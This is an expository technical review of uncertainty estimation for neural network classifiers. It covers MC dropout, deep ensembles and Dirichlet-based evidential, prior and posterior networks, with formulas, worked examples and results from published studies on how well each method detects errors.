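Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets might fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over the weights, ω, and uses the training data to update it to a posterior distribution. It then averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving each its posterior probability:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | data) dω

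Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(ω), and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The first term is small when q favours weights that fit the data. The second keeps q close to the prior, p(ω).

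Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that matches dropout. Each weight matrix is Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where Mᵢ contains trainable numbers and zᵢ is a random mask. The mask's entries follow a Bernoulli distribution, so each is 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise. A zero in the mask sets a whole column of Wᵢ to zero, which has the same effect as switching off a unit.

The two terms then turn into familiar parts of training. One random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and this estimate is the usual dropout loss. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is what practitioners call weight decay. For weight decay of strength λ, the match requires

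λ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nτ)

Here N is the number of training examples, l is a length-scale that sets the prior, and τ is the precision of the observations, which equals 1 in classification. For the same prior, doubling the training set therefore halves the corresponding weight decay. On this view, training with dropout and weight decay already fits q, and the T passes at test time estimate the Bayesian average with q in place of the true posterior.

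Gal and Ghahramani link the result to the deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. They also tested a digit classifier on twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. It predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. For the two images it classified as 5, the outputs of 100 passes varied widely, so a user could have referred those images to a person. The demonstration does not show that MC dropout would catch more errors than the softmax baseline over a whole test set.

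### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, reject the Bayesian interpretation. Dropout masks can produce only a finite number of networks, so the approximate posterior q gives zero probability to every other network, almost certainly including the true model. They showed this with a ten-weight regression model whose exact posterior is known. None of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions produced by the possible masks was the true one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for MC dropout and 0.8 to 4.2 for approximations that used normal distributions.

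An ordinary trained network also fails this test, and so would a deep ensemble, because it too is a finite set of networks. An infinite divergence is therefore weak evidence that a method will rank errors badly. Le Folgoc and colleagues make the more relevant criticism that the spread of the 1,024 functions depends heavily on the masking scheme, whatever the true posterior looks like. This is because training sets only the full weights, and all the other functions come from replacing some of those weights with zero. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly conclude that the masked networks are highly correlated and stay close to a single solution, so MC dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

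Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated the spread for a very simple case, correcting an earlier analysis by Ian Osband. Their network adds up K weights, each switched off with probability r, and learns to predict a quantity whose average in the training data is ȳ. After training, the variance of its output is

Var = K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K − Kr + r)²

The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so the variance doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and it doesn't include the noise in the data either. With 500 weights and an average of 10, it gives a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks, changing the dropout rate affected the measured variance much more than making the data ten times as noisy, which raised it from 0.058 to 0.076 at the lower rate and from 0.214 to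 0.249 at the higher one.

A larger, non-linear network trained on noisy data around a constant value behaved similarly. When its last layer had a bias term, which dropout does not affect, training drove all the weights to zero, and the bias alone produced the output. Every pass then gave the same output, so the measured uncertainty was zero. Without the bias, the variance was constant, at a level that depended on the dropout rate.

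A spread of the wrong size may not harm failure detection. Suppose dropout adds the same random variation to every input's logit gap in a two-class problem. Averaging over the passes then lowers every confidence but keeps the inputs in the same order. The order also stays the same if the variation is a fixed proportion of the gap. MC dropout can rank errors better than the baseline only if the variation differs between inputs with similar gaps, as it does for A and B, and is larger where the network is more often wrong.

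### Learned dropout rates

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept part of this criticism. With a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which makes it fit the data worse. They call this a degeneracy and argue that the rate should be fitted to the data like the other parameters of q. When the rate can change, the KL term for a layer with K inputs is proportional to

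½ l² (1 − r) ‖M‖² − K H(r), where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The entropy H(r) is largest at r = 0.5, so this term pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. The training objective divides the whole KL term by N, so as the amount of data grows, the fit to the data matters more and pushes the rate towards zero.

Gradient methods cannot adjust the dropout rate through a mask of zeros and ones, because the mask does not change smoothly with the rate. Gal and colleagues therefore replace each entry with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one end and varies smoothly with the rate. In a test on synthetic data, increasing the number of training examples from 10 to 10,000 lowered the learned rates from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, and also reduced the epistemic uncertainty.

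This answers the objection that the spread need not shrink as the data grow. It does not guarantee a larger spread for unfamiliar inputs, because each layer uses the same dropout rate for every input. Any difference in spread between inputs still has to come from how the masks interact with the weights.

### Constant uncertainty where the data run out

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the spread of MC dropout's predictions increases where training data are missing. They generated data from a known curve, sin(4x) plus a random quadratic, for x between −1.3 and 1.3, with no points between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. The MC dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

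The study used two reference methods: a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights came from a sampling algorithm designed to draw from the posterior. Both gave narrow 95% intervals near the training points and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The MC dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere. More noise widened it, but about equally in all regions.

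A second experiment used a two-dimensional surface with a circular hole in the training data. The MC dropout network received 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process 500, so that both fitted the training data about equally well. Inside the hole, the network's errors were large but its variance was no higher than elsewhere. Retraining the one-dimensional network from four different random starting weights changed its predictions, but its uncertainty stayed flat. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks with different starting weights, the uncertainty grew in the gap because the networks disagreed most there, and the results came closer to those of the Bayesian methods without dropout. This approach requires training several networks, as a deep ensemble does.

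Gal and Ghahramani, however, found that the uncertainty of their networks with ReLU units grew beyond the end of a series of carbon dioxide measurements, while with tanh units it stayed bounded. Those networks were far larger, with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues found that both Bayesian neural networks and MC dropout failed to give high uncertainty away from the data on a two-dimensional toy problem. Dropout may therefore not be the only cause of a flat spread.

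Djupskås and colleagues tested only small regression problems with a fixed dropout rate, so their study does not cover learned rates or measure how well MC dropout finds a classifier's errors. They write that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method. In the version published in January 2026, they softened the abstract's conclusion from MC dropout "is not as reliable" as traditional Bayesian approaches to "may not be as reliable". If classifiers behave like the regression models in the study, MC dropout will usually rank predictions much as the softmax baseline does, which would fit the small differences that Corbière and colleagues measured.

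### Accuracy, retraining and the dropout rate

Dropout can improve a network that would otherwise overfit. Gal and colleagues measured this on CamVid, a dataset of road scenes, using a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Their metric was intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.

| Training | Dropout at test time | Intersection over union |
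|---|---|---|
| No dropout | Off | 65.8% |
| Dropout rate of 0.2 | Off | 67.1% |
| Dropout rate of 0.2 | On, averaged | 67.2% |
| Learned dropout rates | Off | 67.2% |
| Learned dropout rates | On, averaged | 67.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training with dropout, and getting it takes only one forward pass at test time. Averaging over many passes added 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Averaging can help more, as it did for Jaeger and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier.

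Too much dropout lowers accuracy, especially in small networks, because each pass uses only part of the network. For networks with 50 hidden units, Gal and Ghahramani chose rates of only 0.05 and 0.005. The best rate also differs between layers. In Gal and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the learned rates in the first two layers fell to zero once there was enough training data, while later layers kept some dropout. With these learned rates, the classifier reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as with rates tuned by hand.

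A network trained without dropout usually has to be retrained before MC dropout is useful. Its units have come to depend on each other, and each layer was trained on the full output of the layer before it, so random masks produce combinations of signals that never occurred in training. The passes may therefore disagree because the masks damage the network, even on familiar inputs. The Bayesian argument does not apply either, because it relies on training with masks to fit q.

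Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training regularises the network and how much predictions vary between passes. Users often choose the rate that gives the best accuracy, which may not be the one that ranks errors best. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that MC dropout is less well calibrated than ensembles largely because it depends on the rate, and recommends finding the rate with a search algorithm. Each candidate rate normally needs its own training run. Gal and colleagues estimate that learning the rates instead can save weeks for large vision models.

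The dropout rate affects the spread more in some experiments than in others. In Gal and Ghahramani's tanh networks, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty by the end of training. Under Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, the variance would more than double between those rates, although the formula describes a much simpler network. Verdoja and Kyrki also found that the spread grows with the size of the output, especially when dropout comes just before the last layer, and they suggest restricting dropout to inner layers when outputs vary widely. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, nevertheless describes last-layer dropout as common practice. It takes less computation because the earlier layers need to run only once per input. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, last-layer dropout clearly improves on an ordinary softmax but recovers only part of the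 benefit of dropout throughout the network.

### How many passes are enough?

More passes reduce the random error in the average but do not correct a wrong spread. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of T, the number of passes. For input A in the earlier example, the standard error of the average probability is about 0.12 with 10 passes and 0.04 with 100. The true averages of A and B differ by 0.16, so 10 passes would sometimes put them in the wrong order. Differences between masks tend to be smaller in a large network, where each unit has less effect on the output.

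Estimates of mutual information are too low on average when the number of passes is small. With one pass the estimate is always zero, and with two it averages 0.18 for input A, about half the true value of 0.36. A threshold chosen with 100 passes would therefore be too high for a system that runs only a few.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their figures but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Verdoja and Kyrki used 300 for their non-linear networks, and the Alan Turing Institute's guidance page *Monte Carlo Dropout* gives a medical imaging example with at least 50. With any finite number of random passes, a scan near the rejection threshold can fall above it on one run and below it on the next. A clinic can prevent this by using one fixed set of masks for every scan, but its results will then depend on which masks it drew.

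## Why do deep ensembles make fewer errors, and when do their members disagree?

The members of a deep ensemble usually make partly different mistakes, so their average is right on some inputs that individual members get wrong. Averaging also changes which errors remain, and these can be harder to detect with a confidence score.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks that is easier to implement. For a classifier, the steps are:

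1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Give M networks of the same design different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. Optionally, add adversarial examples to the training.
5. Run each new input through all M networks and average their class probabilities.

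A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a prediction that matches the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is one example. If a class is correct 70% of the time, predicting 0.7 for it gives an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.61, and predicting 0.99 gives 1.39. Most classifiers already meet the requirement in step 1 because cross-entropy is their usual loss.

An adversarial example is a training input shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

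x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here ε is about 1% of the input's range. Training on x′ with the original label makes predictions smoother around the training data. This helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and the effect shrank as the ensemble grew. Many later deep ensembles are trained without this step.

Older ensembles, such as those of decision trees, often use bagging, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffling of the data provided enough variation between members.

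In the original comparison, ensembles had better accuracy, likelihood and Brier scores than MC dropout with the same number of forward passes, on both handwritten digits and SVHN. On a test set that mixed digits and letters, MC dropout classified some letters as digits with high confidence, so its accuracy stayed low even among its most confident predictions. That test counts every letter as an error, so it measures out-of-distribution detection more than the detection of errors on ordinary digits.

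Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 20.5% with two, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a recent network that makes predictions from tables. Four members gave about 85% of the improvement that eight did, and further members mainly made the result depend less on which networks were included.

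### Why averaging lowers the loss

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the predicted probability, so the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the members' losses. Suppose two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, with a loss of only 0.693. The difference of 0.511 is called the Jensen gap:

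ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use this gap to measure diversity. It is zero when all members make the same prediction. The guarantee is relative to the ensemble's average member, not its best one, whose loss was 0.105 in the example.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, split the average member loss further. Imagine training every member many times on fresh samples of data. Bias is the loss of a member's typical prediction, and variance measures how far its individual predictions stray from the typical one. The result is an exact decomposition:

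expected ensemble loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Gillis and Trappenberg explain that, for cross-entropy, diversity is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each member's. Here the ensemble's prediction is the normalised geometric mean of the members' predictions, which is the same as averaging their logits. In the example above, the arithmetic and geometric means both give 0.5, and the diversity is again 0.511.

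Averaging logits and averaging probabilities can also select different classes. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) gives a two-class example with three members, whose logits for the first class minus those for the second are 3, 3 and −7. The average difference is negative, so averaging logits selects the second class. The members' probabilities for the first class are 0.953, 0.953 and 0.001, which average 0.64, so the standard method, averaging probabilities, selects the first.

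Members with the same design and training have the same expected bias, so averaging them mainly reduces variance. In an older decomposition of squared error for an ensemble of M members, the members' variance has a weight of 1/M and the covariance between members has a weight of 1 − 1/M. Averaging five members therefore cuts the variance to a fifth if they vary independently, but doesn't reduce it if they all vary together.

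### From a lower loss to fewer errors

The table shows the probability each of three ensemble members assigns to the true class in a two-class problem. A prediction is correct if this probability is above 0.5.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 | Correct |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Correct |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | Correct |
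| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Wrong |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.42 | Wrong |

Each member misclassifies one of the inputs A, B and C, but the average is right on all three. All members misclassify D, so averaging cannot help. On E, one member's confident mistake outweighs the other two members' correct but less confident predictions, so the ensemble is wrong.

A lower loss therefore does not guarantee fewer errors. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) study majority voting, which is similar to averaging, and note that in contrived cases it can double the members' average error rate. They prove that voting does no worse than the average member if the ensemble is "competent". Roughly, this means that for any given split between members who are right and members who are wrong, such as 70% to 30%, the larger group is right at least as often as it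 is wrong. The ensembles they tested met this condition.

### Separate runs reach different solutions

Ensemble members trained on the same data disagree because many sets of weights fit those data well. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) proposed that separate training runs reach solutions that make different predictions, while methods such as dropout sample networks around a single solution.

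The weights of separately trained networks were almost orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. This is weak evidence that the networks predict differently, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. Fort and colleagues therefore compared the predictions directly, using a map that placed networks trained on CIFAR-10 close together if their predictions were similar. Snapshots from three training runs formed three separate groups. Networks made by applying dropout to a finished network stayed near the snapshots from that network's training run.

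They also plotted each network's accuracy against how often it disagreed with a reference network, adjusted for its error rate. Separately trained networks offered a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than dropout samples. The advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. On SVHN images, which were unfamiliar to the networks, a measure of disagreement was 0.384 between separate runs and 0.153 between snapshots of one run.

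Fort and colleagues chose a new dropout rate for each dropout sample, whereas MC dropout normally keeps the rate used in training. Their results still fit the view, described earlier, that masked networks stay close to one solution.

Different starting weights contributed more to the disagreement than different shuffling of the data did. The members also have to separate early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work in which runs that shared the first part of training and then saw the data in different orders ended in the same region of low loss.

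However, networks with different weights can still make nearly the same predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph data, such as linked documents or molecules, converged to nearly the same function from independent starts. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found the same problem in a kind of ensemble that needs fewer weights because its members share most of them. Its four members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar inputs, while the members of a deep ensemble often did. It is therefore safer to measure how much the members' predictions disagree than to assume that an ensemble is diverse.

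### Does disagreement find errors that the average misses?

Mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement, is one part of predictive entropy. Bernardino and Aparicio tested whether disagreement helps to find errors beyond what entropy already does. They kept the predicted classes fixed, so that only the ranking of the predictions could differ.

The test used simulated data and ensembles of 3 to 50 members. Each case was either ordinary or "shifted", and members' individual noise was usually larger in shifted cases. A reviewer could check 10% of the cases. Ranking cases by mutual information alone caught fewer errors than ranking them by entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. A score that combined the average logit with the members' spread, using a formula derived from the simulation's own model, caught at most 3.7 points more than entropy.

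Disagreement adds little because individual noise largely cancels in the average. For an ensemble that averages logits, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that knowing the spread can change the estimated probability of an error by at most

0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

where τ₀ and τ₁ are the standard deviations of the individual noise in ordinary and shifted cases, and s is that of the ambiguity shared by all members. With τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the limit is 0.22 for three members, 0.07 for ten and 0.01 for fifty. Adding members makes it easier to recognise a shifted case but reduces how much this reveals about whether the ensemble is wrong.

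The simulation assumes noise that is independent between members and involves no trained networks. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) provides a small test of a deep ensemble on real images from CIFAR-100. The table shows the result of one run, with the same predictions ranked in two ways.

| Confidence score | Accuracy at 80% coverage | AURC |
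|---|---|---|
| Highest averaged probability | 94.2% | 0.028 |
| Mutual information | 92.4% | 0.034 |

Mutual information is worse at detecting errors because it misses inputs for which all members give similarly uncertain predictions. It was slightly better than entropy at recognising images from another dataset, with an AUROC of 82.5% against 81.9%. The highest averaged probability is the better default for detecting errors on data similar to the training set.

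### Why the remaining errors can be harder to detect

Averaging corrects an error most easily when the members disagree, and disagreement tends to lower the ensemble's confidence. An ensemble may therefore mainly correct errors that a confidence threshold would have caught anyway. In the table of five inputs, the ensemble is right about A, B and C with a confidence of 0.67 but wrong about D with a confidence of 0.70. A user who refers the least confident predictions first would refer the three correct ones before the error on D.

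For a larger example, suppose a single network classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly. Five of its ten errors have the lowest confidence, and each of the other five has lower confidence than only 54 of the 90 correct predictions. Now suppose an ensemble corrects the five low-confidence errors and leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged.

| Measure | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
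| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| AUGRC | 0.0230 | 0.0218 |
| Errors accepted if the user refers nothing | 10 | 5 |
| Errors accepted if the user refers the five least confident predictions | 5 | 5 |

Failure AUROC falls sharply although the ensemble makes half as many errors. Even if averaging moved the corrected inputs to the top of the ranking, the AUROC would reach only 0.62. AUGRC improves slightly, but a user who always refers five inputs still misses the same five errors.

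Averaging can also make errors easier to detect. If one network is 95% confident in a wrong class and two others give that class 60%, the averaged prediction is still wrong, but its confidence drops to 72%. Whether failure AUROC rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

### Members that make the same mistakes

When members confidently agree on a wrong class, the ensemble makes the same mistake with high confidence. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures this as "wrong agreement", the share of comparisons in which two members give the same wrong answer. For example, five members form ten pairs, so three inputs give 30 comparisons. If both members give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, wrong agreement is 0.4. General disagreement is less informative because two members can give different answers that are both wrong.

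According to Theisen and colleagues, the fraction of errors that voting removes in a competent ensemble cannot exceed the disagreement rate divided by the members' average error rate. If members are wrong on 10% of inputs on average and two randomly chosen members disagree on 4%, voting can remove at most 40% of the errors, which would lower the error rate to 6%. If the members were wrong on only 5% of inputs, the same disagreement rate would allow voting to remove up to 80% of the errors.

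The ratio tends to be low for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of width and batch size. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 had members with no training errors. They also fine-tuned 25 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, for each of seven language tasks. The ratio was below 1 on all seven, and voting helped little.

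Other results with BERT are similar. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, eight members raised accuracy on a sentiment task from 92.5% to 93.2%, removing about 9% of the errors. The gain was much larger for a pretrained image network that was trained further with ten passes through 1,020 photographs of flowers. Four members raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 91.5%, removing 38% of the errors. Pretraining therefore does not by itself make an ensemble redundant. The members may have differed more because the training was short.

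### Why forcing members to differ can backfire

Diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, and training members to disagree usually changes both. Abe and colleagues tested this with 574 ensembles, adding terms to the training loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no statistically significant difference to another 29%. In an ensemble of three ResNet18 networks on ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

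Large networks already classify most inputs correctly and with high confidence. If three members all give the correct class a probability of 0.98, they can disagree much more only if at least one lowers that probability. Lowering one member's to 0.50 reduces the average to 0.82, which could also hurt failure detection because it makes a correct prediction less confident. A training method cannot restrict the extra disagreement to future errors unless it can already identify which inputs will be misclassified. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test inputs on which disagreement increased.

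The members of the singular value ensembles in the 2026 paper share a pretrained network, and each learns its own scaling of the network's weights. The table shows the effect of both too little and too much variation, using results for four members on the flower photographs as the random differences between their starting values increase.

| Size of starting differences | Accuracy | Average mutual information |
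|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 94.9% | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 76.3% | 0.106 |

*NeuroTrails* (2025), which trains a network with several sparse output branches, similarly found that the branches of its most accurate version disagreed on slightly fewer test inputs than the members of a full ensemble (14.6% against 15.4%). *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns of "learner collusion", in which members trained together learn to differ in ways that do not improve their predictions on new data.

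Combining different network designs adds diversity without making the members worse. Abe and colleagues compared more than 1,000 ensembles and found that mixing designs helped slightly when the members were equally accurate, but choosing more accurate members helped far more. The best ensembles combined strong networks that made nearly identical predictions. Such members also share most of their errors, so they disagree little on the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, which limits how much disagreement can help a confidence score detect those errors.

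## How does a Dirichlet network express uncertainty, and does it measure what it claims to?

A Dirichlet network is designed to estimate in one forward pass the uncertainty that a deep ensemble estimates from the differences between its members' predictions. It outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities. But training labels give only the class of each example, not how wide this distribution should be. Critics argue that the width therefore depends mostly on the designer's settings, which would undermine its use as a measure of what the network has not learned.

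### A distribution over class probabilities

A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has K positive parameters, α₁, …, α_K, whose sum is S. It gives the class probabilities p₁, …, p_K a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

The probability of class k has mean p̂ₖ = αₖ / S and variance p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1). The relative sizes of the parameters set the mean prediction, and their sum S sets how tightly the distribution clusters around it. Vacuity is K / S, so it equals 1 when every parameter is 1 and falls as the parameters grow.

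The table compares three possible outputs for a three-class problem, with entropy and mutual information in nats.

| Dirichlet parameters | Highest average probability | Standard deviation of the first class's probability | Vacuity | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.236 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 0.333 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 1.088 | 0.011 |
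| (28, 1, 1) | 0.933 | 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.028 |

With parameters (1, 1, 1), the density is the same everywhere, so every combination of class probabilities is equally likely. With (30, 30, 30), the class probabilities are almost certainly close to one third each. A softmax output would be one third per class in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. With (28, 1, 1), the first class has an average probability of 93%.

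Expected entropy and mutual information mean the same as they do for an ensemble, except that the average is over the whole Dirichlet distribution instead of a few members. The expected entropy can be computed without sampling, as ψ(S + 1) − Σₖ p̂ₖ ψ(αₖ + 1), where ψ is the digamma function.

The parameters can also serve as counts. Someone who knows nothing about a die can start from (1, 1, 1) and add one to a side's parameter each time that side comes up. If the first side comes up 27 times in a row, the parameters become (28, 1, 1). A classifier rarely has repeated observations of the exact input it is classifying, so a Dirichlet network has to estimate the counts.

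### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, call the estimated count for a class its evidence. They replace the softmax with an activation such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The network then outputs the evidence eₖ for each class k, and αₖ = eₖ + 1. In a ten-class problem, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give S = 50. The vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2, and the favoured class has an average probability of 41/50 = 0.82.

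The training loss is the squared error between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. It splits into two parts:

Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first part falls as the average prediction approaches the label, and the second falls as the distribution narrows. Sensoy and colleagues also derived two logarithmic losses, but found that they were less stable and produced too much evidence.

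The second part creates a problem, because extra evidence lowers the loss even when it favours no class. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.833 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.674 for (30, 30, 30). Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty on evidence for wrong classes:

λₜ · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

α̃ is the network's output with the correct class's parameter set to 1 and the others unchanged. For an output of (28, 1, 1), the KL divergence is zero if the first class is correct and 4.11 if the second is. For (30, 30, 30), it is 3.76 whichever class is correct, which far outweighs the gain from a narrower distribution. The penalty's weight, λₜ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could push evidence to zero before the network has learned to classify difficult examples.

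This method needs only ordinary labelled data. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1, vacuity rose sharply after about 50 degrees, while a softmax network confidently classified the image as 2 and then as 5. Rejecting predictions with high vacuity also raised accuracy on the rest, to 100% at the strictest thresholds. Vacuity therefore gave some information about errors, but the experiment did not test whether it gave more than the network's own class probabilities. The researchers used entropy instead of vacuity to compare the method with others.

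### Prior networks and posterior networks

Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced prior networks in 2018. A prior network learns to output a narrow distribution for ordinary training examples and a flat one for out-of-distribution examples. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, write its loss as

D(Dir(1 + νy), output) + γ · D(Dir(1, …, 1), output)

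The first term applies to labelled examples and the second to out-of-distribution examples. D is a KL divergence, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. ν sets how narrow the target distribution is, and γ sets the weight of the out-of-distribution examples. Typical values of ν are 100 and 1,000. With three classes and ν = 100, the target for an example of the first class is (101, 1, 1).

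KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and prior networks have been trained with both the forward and the reverse order. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to the first or the second class. In the forward version, the target is a mixture of the Dirichlets (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1), which has two separate peaks. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only by spreading out, which can lower accuracy, so this version needs an additional classification loss. The reverse version combines the two targets into (51, 51, 1), which a network can match exactly.

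Prior networks need out-of-distribution training examples, which are hard to choose because the user doesn't yet know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Shen and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images as these examples when training a prior network for CIFAR-10. They found that the network detected other unfamiliar images better when they removed batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales signals using statistics from a batch of examples.

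Posterior networks, which Bertrand Charpentier, Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann introduced in 2020, need no out-of-distribution examples. They obtain evidence from a density model, which estimates how common an input's features are among the training examples of each class:

αₖ(x) = 1 + Nₖ · p(z | k)

Here z stands for the features the network computes from input x, Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k, and p(z | k) is the estimated density of z in that class. Where there are no similar training examples, the densities should be close to zero and the parameters should return to (1, …, 1). The loss for an example of class y is

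ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) − λ · h(Dir(α))

The first two terms are the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. The last term rewards a wide distribution, because h is the differential entropy, which is largest when the density is flat. A related method, belief matching, uses essentially the same loss but takes the parameters directly from the network's outputs.

A density model helps only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with two features so that they could plot the features. The density model correctly gave high uncertainty to empty regions, but the network placed out-of-distribution images in the same region as ordinary ones. Researchers call this feature collapse.

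| Network | Term that fits the labels | What controls the spread | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Expected squared error | Penalty on evidence for wrong classes | Labelled examples |
| Prior | KL divergence from a narrow target | ν, and a flat target for out-of-distribution examples | Labelled and out-of-distribution examples |
| Posterior | Expected cross-entropy | Density model and entropy term with weight λ | Labelled examples |

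### Which output should serve as the confidence score?

A Dirichlet network provides several measures of uncertainty. The highest average probability and the entropy of the average prediction reflect total uncertainty. Vacuity, mutual information and differential entropy mainly reflect the width of the Dirichlet distribution.

These scores can rank predictions differently. Suppose the outputs (30, 30, 30) and (28, 1, 1) both describe their inputs accurately. About two thirds of predictions will be wrong on inputs like the first, but only 7% on inputs like the second. The highest average probability correctly ranks the first as riskier. Vacuity ranks the second as riskier because the first contains more evidence in total, even though that evidence is evenly divided among the classes. A user who sends the inputs with the highest vacuity to a person would therefore send the second input and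 accept the prediction on the first, which is more likely to be wrong.

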